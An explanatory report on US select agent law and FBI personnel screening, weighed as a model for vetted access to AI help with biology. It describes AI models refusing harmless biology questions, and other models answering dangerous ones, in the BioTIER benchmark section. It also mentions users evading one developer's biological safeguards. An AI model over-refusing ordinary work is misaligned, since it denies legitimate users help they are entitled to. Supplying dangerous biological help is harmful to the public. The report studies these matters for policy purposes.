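# Select agent rules and personnel reliability screening as a model for vetted access to AI help with biology

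## Select agent rules, AI help with biology, and the argument from one to the other

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a United States government list of those that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The list has 63 entries, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page. They include the bacterium that causes anthrax, the smallpox virus, the foot-and-mouth disease virus, a bacterium that attacks plants, and the toxin ricin. With few exemptions, nobody in the United States may keep, use or transfer a select agent without the government's approval. One exemption covers a diagnostic laboratory that finds an agent in a patient's sample, provided it reports the finding and then destroys the sample or transfers it as the rules direct.

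The health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, oversees agents that sicken people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the agriculture department, oversees agents that sicken animals or plants. The two agencies share oversight of agents that threaten both people and animals. An organisation that passes their review becomes a registered entity. In 2024 there were 230 registered entities, including universities, companies and government laboratories, and the programme made 196 inspections. Everyone who will handle an agent must also pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks records for anything that legally bars them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a briefing for members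 of Congress, gives a figure of 8,516 registered individuals.

AI systems do not appear on any such list, though biologists now use them for much of their work. A biologist can ask a general AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to summarise papers, explain a method, plan an experiment or suggest why the last one failed. Developers train narrower biological AI tools on biological data for tasks such as predicting the shape of a protein or proposing a new stretch of DNA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), researchers use AI to trace the genetic basis of traits, to design compounds that might become drugs, and to run laboratories where machines carry out experiments with little or no human participation.

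The same help could serve someone who wants to cause disease. A model might supply knowledge or skill that the person lacks, which people in the field call uplift, or a design tool might produce a dangerous DNA sequence that current screening software fails to recognise. The Congressional Research Service cautions that someone must still make and test a design, and that it may not work. Evading a safeguard also does not prove bad intent. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that people had evaded its biological safeguards, including those that block users in certain regions. They were working scientists, and the company did not assert that they meant harm.

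No law restricts access to AI help with biology the way the select agent rules restrict access to pathogens. Congress has enacted no broad authority over AI in biology, and the White House's 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern. Some AI developers have begun to reserve part of their models' biological help for users they have approved, an arrangement known as trusted access. Several authors have found a precedent in the select agent rules. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that the Federal Select Agent Program is in some respects a good model for licensing AI, because it requires a licence from the research stage onwards and only for high-risk activities. The study also judged the program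 poor at handling pathogens that nobody has engineered yet.

### How the rules grew, 1995 to 2002

Before 1995, federal criminal law dealt with germs as weapons. Since 1990 it had been a crime to possess a biological agent "for use as a weapon" (the wording is still in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), so prosecutors had to prove what the owner meant to do with it. Laboratories could send human pathogens to one another without registering or reporting the shipment, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's twentieth-anniversary history (2023).

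In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist and former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. They were priced at $300 and sold by the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, the world's largest repository of microorganisms. Harris worked as a well and tank inspector for a food-testing laboratory. The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail* reports that a spokesman for the laboratory said Harris had used its certification without permission, and that police said he had falsely claimed to own a laboratory.

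The repository filled the order. Its staff grew suspicious after Harris pestered them about it, and they alerted the authorities, who found the vials in the glove compartment of his car and carbines and blasting caps at his house. The bacteria had lost much of their potency. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports that prosecutors were shaken to find that no federal law restricted possession of the germ. They could charge Harris only with fraud, for lying in the order. He pleaded guilty to one count and received eighteen months' probation, which the Justice Department (1998) dates to April 1997. If he had told the truth in the order and the repository had still filled it, he would have broken no law unless prosecutors could show that he wanted a weapon.

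Congress responded within a year, in section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. The U.S. Congress' *104th Congress Public Law 132* directed the health secretary to list agents that could severely threaten public health, after weighing how each one affects people, how it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. The secretary also had to write rules for transferring listed agents, with safeguards against access by terrorists and other criminals. The CDC then began to register the laboratories that shipped and received the agents. This closed the gap Harris had used, because a supplier could no longer mail plague to a buyer whose credentials nobody had checked.

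Another gap was that section 511 regulated only transfers of hazardous agents, even though Congress had declared in the section's opening findings that government should regulate both "the transfer and possession" of them. A laboratory could keep anthrax in its freezer without registering it, so long as it never shipped any, as the laboratory magazine MLO explained in *Congress considers greater federal oversight of labs handling select agents*.

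The effect of that omission became clear in the autumn of 2001, when someone posted four letters containing anthrax. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* history. (The FBI later attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job gave him access to anthrax.) On 6 November Senator Dianne Feinstein asked James Caruso, of the FBI's counterterrorism division, how many laboratories in the country handled the bacterium. "We do not know that at this time," Caruso replied. Feinstein was surprised, according to the record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Germs, Toxins and Terror* (2002). She had supposed that investigators could get the names of everybody who had handled the material from a limited number of sources and track them down, but they had no register of holders to start from.

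Eleven days before that hearing, the USA PATRIOT Act had made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justified. Police could now intervene before anyone had built a weapon. James Reynolds of the Justice Department told the senators that waiting for a weapon might mean acting too late. The Act also created the category of restricted persons, who may not possess a select agent for any purpose. They included people convicted of serious crimes or under indictment for them, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally and people whom a court had committed to a mental institution. The 1996 law had regulated transfers of agents but had not barred any class of person from possessing them.

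The Act of 2001 set up no way to check whether someone was barred, which limited the bar's usefulness. Caruso agreed with Feinstein that people doing research on deadly pathogens did not necessarily undergo the background investigations that other occupations require. Laboratories still did not have to declare what they held. Feinstein also complained that prosecutors had to show why a particular individual should not have a pathogen.

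Congress addressed these omissions in June 2002 with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act. In a law review article, Ryan (2005) counted the lack of restrictions on possession and use among the main problems the Act addressed. The Act (U.S. Congress, *107th Congress Public Law 188*) gave holders of listed agents 90 days to notify the government. After that, they had to register possession and use as well as transfers, admit inspectors, and promptly report any theft or loss. The Attorney General had to check organisations and their staff against the restricted categories and for suspected links to terrorism, and delegated this work to the FBI. Possession without registration now carries up to five years in prison, and breaches of the regulations carry civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. A companion part of the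 same title gave the agriculture department its own list and comparable powers for the first time.

The rules took effect in stages during 2003. By the end of that year, 521 entities were registered with the programme. Two years earlier, the FBI could not determine how many laboratories worked with anthrax.

Ronald Atlas, president-elect of the American Society for Microbiology, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2001) that since 1999 the society had supported registration of every facility that had select agents, provided the rules did not hinder legitimate research or the diagnosis and treatment of disease.

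### The argument in five premises

The argument for applying this model to AI needs five premises; it is not enough that pathogens and some AI answers are both dangerous. Two examples help to distinguish the premises: a locked freezer in a registered laboratory, and a hosted AI model, which runs on its developer's computers and which users reach over the internet.

1. **The danger lies in an identifiable set of things.** The freezer holds labelled vials, and anyone can compare the labels with the government's list; the developer of the hosted model would need some comparable way to mark off the requests or answers that matter.
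2. **A gatekeeper can pick out beforehand the people to refuse.** The laboratory waits for the FBI's answer before it gives a new technician the key; the developer would examine an applicant before it relaxed the model's refusals.
3. **Someone holds the thing and can withhold it.** The laboratory owns the freezer and can change the lock; the developer controls the computers on which the model runs and can close an account.
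4. **People who meet a refusal cannot easily get the thing elsewhere.** A technician without a key finds no other freezer that will open; a user whom the developer turns away finds no other model, book or adviser that gives the same help.
5. **Legitimate users can bear the cost.** Vaccine researchers put up with the forms, the waiting and the inspections and go on working with what is in the freezer; biologists who use the model would put up with identity checks and delays and go on using it.

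If all five hold, vetting users would keep dangerous help from many of the people who would misuse it, and the burden on useful research would be tolerable.

Each premise has a counterpart in the statutes. The 1996 list depends on the first premise, the 2001 restricted categories on the second, and the 2002 registration of holders on the third. The fourth premise explains why it is a crime to transfer an agent to an unregistered person as well as to hold one without registration, because one careless supplier would undo the caution of all the others. Congress wrote the fifth into law in 1996, when it found that people with legitimate objectives should continue to have access for clinical and research purposes, and the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* still calls for "appropriate availability" for research and education.

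If the first premise is false, the gatekeeper does not know when to ask for credentials, and if the second is false, the gatekeeper learns nothing useful from them. If the third is false, there is no gate. If the fourth is false, the gate works but people can go around it. If the fifth is false, the gate might stop every attacker and still do more harm than good by delaying vaccines and treatments. None of the five has to hold perfectly. A check that stops or slows some attackers may be worth having, so it matters how far each premise holds and for which kinds of help.

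### Item, person and institution

Vetted access can involve checks on any of three things: the item someone wants, the person who wants it, and the institution that vouches for the person or takes responsibility for the item. The select agent rules require all three. *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) sets out the requirements in a table. Laboratories must keep inventories of agents and document their transfer. People must pass the security risk assessment and complete training. The institution must write security and biosafety plans and appoint a responsible official, who answers to the government for compliance. For Tier 1 agents, those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, the rules are stricter in all three areas, and the institution must keep judging whether each person remains suitable.

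The Harris case shows that the outcome of a check can depend on whether it examines the item, the person or the institution. A check on the item would have flagged his order at once, because plague bacteria would obviously be on any list. A check on the person might have missed him, because the 2001 categories covered matters such as criminal record, immigration status and drug use, but not membership of a white supremacist group. A check on the institution would probably have stopped the sale with a single telephone call, because his employer had never authorised the purchase.

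With a hosted AI model, the item is the request or the answer, and the person is whoever uses the account. It is less clear which organisation corresponds to the institution. A registered laboratory both keeps the agent and supervises the people who handle it, so the government can hold one body responsible for both. An AI developer keeps the model, but the user works for another organisation, which the developer may know only by name, or for none at all. Anderson-Samways and Acharya's licensing proposal applies to the developer. A trusted access programme makes the developer the gatekeeper and checks the user and, sometimes, the user's employer. Evidence that the government can license and inspect laboratories is directly relevant to licensing developers. It supports trusted access only if someone on the user's side can supervise users as a registered laboratory supervises its own staff.

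## How dangerous agents are listed, and whether AI requests can be sorted the same way

The argument's first premise is that the danger lies in an identifiable set of things. For pathogens and toxins, Congress had two departments identify the set and told them what to consider. The 1996 criteria for human pathogens (harm, spread and available treatment) are still in the U.S. Code, which also lets the health secretary add any other criterion that seems appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people. None of these criteria has a score or threshold, so the list depends on expert judgement.

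The preamble to the latest revision, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, 2024), lists the narrower questions that CDC staff ask. They consider what share of patients die, whether people already have some immunity, how long an agent persists in the environment, how easily someone could produce or genetically alter it, and how heavily an outbreak would burden the health care system. The agriculture department uses five criteria of its own, the last of which covers anything else the secretary considers appropriate to protect animals, plants or the products made from them. According to a proposed rule from the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS, 2024), the agency convenes separate groups of officials from across government to review the plant list, the animal list and any overlap with the health list. Both departments must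 review and republish their lists at least every two years.

Of the 63 entries, the health department alone regulates 36 and the agriculture department alone regulates 19. They share the other eight, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS USDA Select Agents and Toxins List* (2025) calls overlap agents. Anthrax is one of these, because it kills cattle as well as people.

An entry can cover more than one organism or molecule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists the whole genus Ebolavirus, so any virus that biologists later assign to the genus comes under the rules without a new decision. Its entry for conotoxins, poisons found in the venom of cone snails, is a chemical pattern in which several positions can vary, so it also covers molecules that nobody has yet found or made. The regulations also cover genetically modified versions of listed agents, and genetic material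 that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus.

Other provisions exempt dead agents, agents in their natural environment that nobody has collected or cultivated, and small amounts of toxins. The toxin limit applies to the total that one lead researcher, physician or supplier controls, and it ranges from 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxins to 10,000 milligrams for T-2 toxin, a mould poison. Anyone who transfers an amount below the limit must still record the recipient's identity and the legitimate need they claim, and must report suspicious activity to the CDC. For these small amounts, the government relies on the supplier to check the customer, which is close to the AI developer's role in a trusted access programme.

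A laboratory can also ask the government to exclude a weakened strain of an agent, or a less potent form of a toxin, from the rules by submitting evidence that it poses no severe threat. The exclusion ends if someone restores the strain's virulence. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received one new exclusion request, for a strain of African swine fever virus, and refused it.

In 2010 President Barack Obama issued Executive Order 13546, which directed the departments to designate as Tier 1 the listed agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. He also told the departments to explore graded protection for Tier 1 agents and to consider shortening the whole list. The order cites concerns that inconsistent oversight had made compliance costly and complex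 enough to discourage legitimate research. Fifteen of the 63 entries are now in Tier 1, including those for anthrax, plague, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. At the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 registered entities were registered for a Tier 1 agent.

### The revision of December 2024

In its latest revision of the list, the health department removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock and give people a recurring fever. Closely following the statute, it reasoned that few patients die, people rarely infect one another, and treatments exist. All 37 comments on the proposal supported removal. Livestock associations, state veterinarians and laboratories argued that the listing had delayed better vaccines and diagnostic tests and discouraged scientists from entering the field. Of the 236 entities registered in July 2024, 112 were registered for at least one of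 the three species. The department estimated that a laboratory new to the programme had to spend about $29,000 worth of staff time on registration before it could start work on *Brucella*.

A companion rule from the agriculture department (Federal Register, 2024) removed the same three bacteria. It also removed two agents that only the department had regulated, African horse sickness virus and a mildew that attacks maize. APHIS (2024) said in its announcement that removing regulatory barriers would greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics.

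The health department moved Nipah virus to Tier 1 over the objections of nine of the ten people and groups who commented. Bats carry the virus, which can cause fatal inflammation of the brain. Eight of the objectors saw no sufficient reason to single out Nipah from the other listed agents in the highest laboratory risk group. The department replied that the virus passes between people, kills an estimated 40 to 100 per cent of those who fall ill, and can leave survivors with lasting neurological damage. That reply does not compare Nipah with the other agents, so it does not really answer the objection. The decision cost laboratories almost nothing, because all eight entities registered for Nipah already held other Tier 1 agents.

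In two further decisions, practical considerations outweighed the criteria. The department agreed that the bacteria that make botulinum toxin do not meet the standard for Tier 1, since an outbreak caused by the bacteria is unlikely. It kept them there because laboratories would otherwise have had to apply one set of rules to the bacteria and a stricter set to the toxin, sometimes within a single experiment. The department had also proposed to narrow the entry for monkeypox virus to clade I, one of the virus's two main branches. It dropped the idea because common diagnostic tests do not distinguish the two clades, so laboratories relying on those tests could not tell whether they had a listed virus. A laboratory that can show it has clade II is exempt, and one that does not know which clade it has must treat the sample as a select agent.

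The review took nearly five years. The CDC asked for comments on possible changes in March 2020, an advisory committee met seven times that year, and the department published its proposal in January 2024. The changes took effect on 16 January 2025, according to a notice to laboratories in the Federal Select Agent Program's *2025 SA Grams* (2025). The health list had not changed again by February 2026.

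Officials have since turned their attention to agents found in unexpected places. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*, a summary of a CDC notice from September 2026, counts at least 100 discoveries of select agents or toxins in facilities not registered to have them. Even with a clear list, the rules depend on people knowing what they have stored.

### Experiments that need separate approval

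For a few kinds of work, registration to hold an agent is not enough. A restricted experiment needs separate approval from the Federal Select Agent Program, and without that approval nobody may keep what the experiment produces. The regulations define three types:

- giving a select agent resistance to a drug when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could compromise control of the disease (for plant agents, this includes resistance to chemicals);
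- making DNA that contains the genes for a select toxin above a set level of lethality, which at present only botulinum neurotoxin reaches;
- combining SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, with genes that contribute to the virulence of SARS-CoV, the virus behind the outbreak of 2003, or the other way round.

The select agent rules restrict certain experiments as well as possession, so a laboratory that lawfully holds the plague bacterium can still commit an offence by what it does with it. The rule on drug resistance also requires someone to judge whether a change could compromise control of the disease. That rule covers only listed agents, so the same change to an unlisted microbe is not a restricted experiment.

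In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received two requests for restricted experiments, both to produce recombinant botulinum neurotoxin, and approved them. Officials can look closely at two applications a year, but AI developers receive far too many questions about biology to review each one that closely. In January 2024 the agriculture department proposed a new requirement on restricted experiments (Federal Register, 2024), but the final rules in December omitted it and dealt only with the list of agents.

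### Three hard cases

The list includes SARS-CoV but not SARS-CoV-2, although SARS-CoV-2 has killed far more people. By the time anyone could have listed SARS-CoV-2, it was circulating in most countries, so locking up laboratory stocks would not have kept it from anyone. A hybrid of the two viruses does not circulate, so controlling it in the laboratory is worthwhile. In November 2021, HHS listed viruses that result from "any deliberate manipulation" of SARS-CoV-2 to include SARS-CoV virulence genes. This entry defines an agent partly by how someone made it and partly by what the added genes do. The list therefore already contains some judgement by function, written in advance for a case that officials had foreseen.

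A list of dangerous agents gives the government no control over knowledge gained from an unlisted relative of a listed agent. In 2017 it emerged that the virologist David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta had built horsepox virus, which many biologists believe is extinct in nature, from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and Evans published the work in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018. Horsepox is not a select agent, and few scientists regard it as a serious threat to people. But it is related to the smallpox virus, a Tier 1 agent, and critics feared that the knowledge the work produced would help someone recreate smallpox.

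An engineered agent with no relative on the list would fall outside the rules until the departments added it. One example that scientists have discussed at length is the mirror organism, a hypothetical microbe built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Anderson-Samways and Acharya saw this weakness in the program. One commenter on the 2024 rule made the same complaint more broadly and urged HHS to replace its "list-based program" with a "tiered, risk-based program". HHS replied that it already considers how easily an agent spreads, that it might add further tiers at the next review, and that the statute obliges it to keep a list. This legal obligation leaves open whether Congress was right to require a list.

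### Judging by name or by consequence

One reason to keep a list is that possession without registration is a crime, and people ought to know beforehand what the criminal law forbids. A list also makes the rules easy to enforce, because an inspector can compare the contents of a freezer with the laboratory's registration certificate. To charge Larry Wayne Harris with possession under the present rules, prosecutors would need to show only what was in his vials and that he was not registered. The health department valued this clarity enough to accept broader entries for botulinum and monkeypox than the science required, so that laboratories could follow them.

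The case for judging agents by function is that harm depends on what an agent can do. A name is a good guide to what natural pathogens can do, because they change slowly enough for officials to keep up, but it is a poorer guide for agents that someone has deliberately altered. In July 2026 the White House adopted this view for federally funded research in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policies it replaced relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. The select agent rules remain in force alongside the new policy.

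The policy ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by outcome. Work on any disease-causing agent is within the definition if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. The seven outcomes are:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
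2. defeating immunity or a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable or better able to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

All three hard cases look different under these definitions. The policy would cover a modified SARS-CoV-2 if the change made it more harmful or more transmissible, wherever the added genes came from. It covers mirror organisms by name. Recreating horsepox would match the seventh outcome, though reviewers would still have to decide whether it could have serious consequences for society. The policy would not have stopped the actual horsepox experiment, because an American drug company paid for it and the work took place in Canada. The policy applies to institutions that take federal money for life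 sciences research, and according to its text, only new legislation could stop all such research by American organisations.

Judging by outcome also takes far more people and time than checking a list. A lead researcher must first declare in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, a committee of at least five at the researcher's institution weighs the risks and benefits, and an independent federal body then makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers said their work did not qualify. Whether work qualifies depends largely on the word "potential", which the policy takes to mean that relevant experts would expect an outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Competent experts could disagree about that likelihood, which may be why the main penalty is a loss of funding for up to five years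 and the policy creates no new crime. Infectious disease specialists warn that the restrictions could halt carefully regulated work and leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

The policy largely exempts purely computational work, even when it yields a new form of a biological agent. The usual definitions apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a computer-designed agent. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy did not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects. The policy counts an "information hazard" among the harms that can make research dangerous, but it applies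 its controls mainly to laboratory work.

### Why a question is harder to label than a vial

An AI developer handles only information, so it cannot wait until someone works with an agent in a laboratory. It has to decide which questions its model should answer. The obvious shortcut would be to use the government's list and have the model stop whenever a listed agent comes up.

Sorting AI requests by whether they name a listed agent would flag harmless questions and miss dangerous ones. A medical student might ask which antibiotics treat plague, which is caused by a Tier 1 agent, and a historian might ask why countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox, but the answers to both are in textbooks. Someone who asks how to get a DNA supplier to fill an order that its checks ought to stop names no agent, yet a good answer would help with almost any of them. Much of the skill involved in misusing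 biology is similarly general. The methods for handling one virus often carry over to another, so a person who wanted help with a listed virus could ask about a harmless one.

The danger of an AI's answer depends on how detailed it is, what the person already knows and what they ask next, whereas a vial of anthrax is equally dangerous whoever picks it up. A researcher's question about a failed experiment may be word for word the same as an attacker's. DNA orders can also be hard to sort, and the Congressional Research Service notes that software that matches them against known agents could miss some new designs.

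It may still be possible to sort requests, but someone has to sort them within seconds and by what an answer would enable, much as the 2026 policy sorts research.

### A test of how well models sort requests

The fullest published attempt to sort AI requests this way is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *BioTIER* presents a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to measure whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and was included only by consensus. The prompts fall into three sets, each with its own recommendation on access.

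| Set | What it covers | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A narrow group of the most dangerous topics, such as ways round DNA suppliers' checks | 249 | No ordinary user; a few specialists who test safeguards, after deeper vetting |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Methods with real scientific uses and notable potential for misuse, such as detailed help with engineering viruses in general | 149 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them |
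| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and basic or widely known facts about sensitive subjects | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues sort prompts into sets by risk, regardless of whether they mention a select agent. Within the two restricted sets, they separately tag prompts that mention an agent on the American list or on the list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. A developer could use the tag as a second filter and continue to refuse questions about these agents, even from verified scientists.

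The specialists also wrote prompts that would defeat a keyword search. In some dangerous prompts they left the agent unnamed or deliberately obscured it, and they wrote some harmless prompts about bioweapons or virology. The prompts range in tone from academic to casual and in length from one sentence to several paragraphs.

In the spring and early summer of 2026, Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. They counted a response as a refusal if the developer's filter blocked it or if it lacked the substance the prompt asked for. A jury of three other AI models made most of these judgements. Refusal rates on the two restricted sets together ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Results varied much less on the harmless set, where most models answered more than 98 per cent of the prompts, although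 Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent. The strictest models erred mainly by refusing harmless questions that were close to restricted ones, but most of them still answered over 85 per cent of the harmless set.

These figures partly support the first premise. Specialists could agree on where several hundred requests belonged, and the best models matched their judgement most of the time. One kind of error can also fall without a matching rise in the other. When the researchers retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5 per cent of the restricted prompts, up from 45.5 per cent a few weeks earlier, and answered the harmless ones about as often as before.

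But the benchmark probably makes sorting look easier than it is. It includes only prompts that the specialists agreed on, and real users will send plenty that specialists would disagree about. The researchers also tested only single questions, in English, without the tricks that people use to get round safeguards. They recorded whether a model gave the substance of an answer but didn't check whether the answer was correct or would help anyone, so the results measure how strictly models refuse and provide little evidence of how much harm the answers could do.

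Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one theme in the most dangerous set, and even the four strictest answered up to 83 per cent of them. The researchers withheld the theme's subject. Anyone who reads the select agent list can see what it omits, but finding this gap in the models' refusals took a purpose-built test. Only ten of the 398 prompts were usually refused by every model. Nine came from the most dangerous set, and the tenth, from the dual-use set, involved a select agent. That would fit the suspicion that models recognise notorious names more readily than dangerous methods, though a single prompt is weak evidence.

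Users of AI models also get less notice of rule changes than laboratories do. The departments took nearly five years to revise their list, published their reasons and answered comments. In the BioTIER tests, three of the four models tested twice changed markedly within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 15 and 12 percentage points fewer of the restricted prompts. Fast changes help when a developer finds a gap in its safeguards, but a biologist who plans a year's work around a model could lose its help within a couple of months.

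Even a small error rate would matter because dangerous requests are presumably rare. If one biology question in 10,000 were dangerous, and a filter caught 95 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly refused 1 per cent of the others, it would turn away about a hundred harmless questions for every dangerous one it stopped. A laboratory that checks labels against a list has no comparable problem, because vials are seldom mislabelled.

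A developer can reduce that problem by checking who the user is when the filter flags a request, as Marshall and colleagues recommend for the dual-use set. The filter then only has to recognise the kind of question that calls for credentials, without separating a vaccine researcher's question from an attacker's identical one. The second premise concerns whether a developer can use credentials to tell those two people apart.

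## The FBI security risk assessment of individuals

In the security risk assessment required by the select agent rules, FBI analysts check whether an applicant falls into any of the categories set by law. They leave it to the laboratory to judge whether the applicant is honest, stable and good at the job.

### From request to approval

When a university laboratory hires a technician to work on a listed virus, she cannot apply for approval herself. Under the U.S. Code, the registered laboratory must first decide that she has a legitimate need to handle the virus and then send her name to the government. The rules count anyone who could get hold of an agent as having access, so a cleaner who could open the freezer needs approval just as a virologist does. The cleaner does not need approval if the laboratory adds locks that keep the cleaner out of the freezer or has an approved colleague stay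 with the cleaner throughout.

The laboratory's responsible official enters the request in the programme's online system, which generates an identifying number for the technician. The technician keeps the same number if she moves to another laboratory, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*.

She then fills in form FD-961. According to the FBI's *FD-961 Instructions*, she provides any aliases, every state she has lived in since she was 18, any citizenship she has renounced, her social security number, her email addresses and a recent photograph. She then answers yes, no or unsure to nine questions, one for each category of restricted person. If she answers yes or unsure, she must include a statement and supporting papers, such as court documents. A knowingly false answer can lead to up to five years in prison. She also agrees to let the Justice Department obtain her financial,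 police, intelligence and medical records, including her mental health history. The government estimates that the form takes an hour and a half.

The responsible official checks and signs the form, and local police take two sets of the applicant's fingerprints. The laboratory sends the form and fingerprints directly to the FBI, whose Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group in Clarksburg, West Virginia, has done the assessments since April 2003.

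The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), a set of slides for laboratories, names more than a dozen sources that analysts search. The analysts compare an applicant's fingerprints with FBI, military, immigration and Canadian police records. They look up the applicant's name in court records, police incident reports, lists of wanted people, terrorism records and records of people refused a firearm. They also check mental health records from the defence and veterans' departments, and classified FBI databases that cover ongoing investigations.

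The FBI reports its finding, and the CDC or APHIS decides whether to grant access. Until the agency approves the technician, the laboratory may not let her near the virus without an escort.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found that the FBI routinely completed assessments in 45 days or less. Processing had been much slower at first. In November 2003 the FBI had 3,855 applications pending, and that month the health department amended its rules to allow provisional access while people waited. By June 2004 the backlog was down to 401. The 45-day figure is now more than twenty years old, so it is a weak guide to current waits. As recently as July 2024 the FBI did not accept electronic signatures or electronic fingerprints, and its list of common mistakes included pages without initials, unsigned fingerprint cards and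 nicknames.

A responsible official can ask the programme to speed up a check for good cause, such as a public health emergency or a short visit by a prominent researcher. A foreign visitor must already be in the United States with valid immigration status. If the laboratory sends the form before the visitor arrives, the FBI finds no record of legal entry and classes the visitor as a restricted person.

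Approval lasts up to three years, although the statute allows five between checks. During that time, the FBI receives an automatic notice if police arrest the technician. If she was born abroad, the FBI also enrols her in a Homeland Security service that sends an alert when biometrics later submitted to the department's database match hers. To renew, she sends a new form within 90 days of the expiry date, usually without new fingerprints. The programme can cancel her approval at any time if relevant new information appears.

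### The grounds for refusal

The U.S. Code defines a restricted person as someone in any of nine categories. The FBI's instructions narrow some of them and widen others.

| Category | How the FBI interprets it |
|---|---|
| Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | Includes formal charges that a prosecutor brings without a grand jury |
| Convicted of such a crime | The maximum possible sentence counts, even if the court gave probation; foreign convictions count, but expunged or pardoned ones do not |
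| Fugitive from justice | An outstanding civil traffic citation is not enough |
| Unlawful user of a controlled drug | Analysts may infer current use from a conviction or failed drug test within the past year; marijuana counts even where state law permits it |
| Unlawfully in the United States | Includes people who have overstayed a visa; a work permit alone does not give lawful status |
| Found by a court or similar body to be dangerous or incompetent through mental illness, or committed to a mental institution | Voluntary admission and admission for observation do not count |
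| National of a state sponsor of terrorism, or agent of its government | Permanent residents escape the nationality bar, but nobody who acts for such a government does |
| Dishonourably discharged from the armed forces | Other discharges, such as those for bad conduct, do not count |
| Member or agent of a terrorist organisation | Includes groups that the State Department has not designated, if they engage in terrorist activity |

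In 2004 Congress added the last category and the part of the seventh about agents of foreign governments. The March 2023 version of the form lists Syria, Iran, Sudan and North Korea as state sponsors of terrorism, but the legal bar depends on which designations are in effect at the time.

Officials have no discretion over these nine categories. Under the current rule, *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* in the Code of Federal Regulations, access "will be denied or revoked" for anyone in them. A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent can also go to prison for up to ten years, whether or not they applied for approval.

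The 2002 Act added grounds on which officials may refuse access, limit it or leave it alone. They apply when a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects someone of:

- committing one of a listed set of terrorism offences;
- knowing involvement with an organisation that engages in terrorism or in intentional crimes of violence;
- being an agent of a foreign power.

The health secretary consults the Attorney General in deciding what to do about such a suspicion. The regulations contain one further discretionary ground, which applies when refusal is necessary to protect public health and safety. They set no test of necessity, so this ground gives officials far more latitude than the rest of the scheme.

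Larry Wayne Harris would be treated differently under the present grounds than under those of 2001. Officials might have refused him for belonging to Aryan Nations, under the discretionary ground on violent organisations, if a federal agency had suspected the group of violent crimes and known he was a member. Now that he has pleaded guilty to fraud, his conviction would probably bar him automatically, even though he received only probation.

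### Refusal and appeal

If the programme refuses the technician access, it notifies her and the laboratory. If a refused person already has access, the laboratory must end it at once by taking back their keys or cancelling their entry cards. The programme also recommends in some cases that the laboratory review its inventory and entry records, for example if the person behaved suspiciously while they had access.

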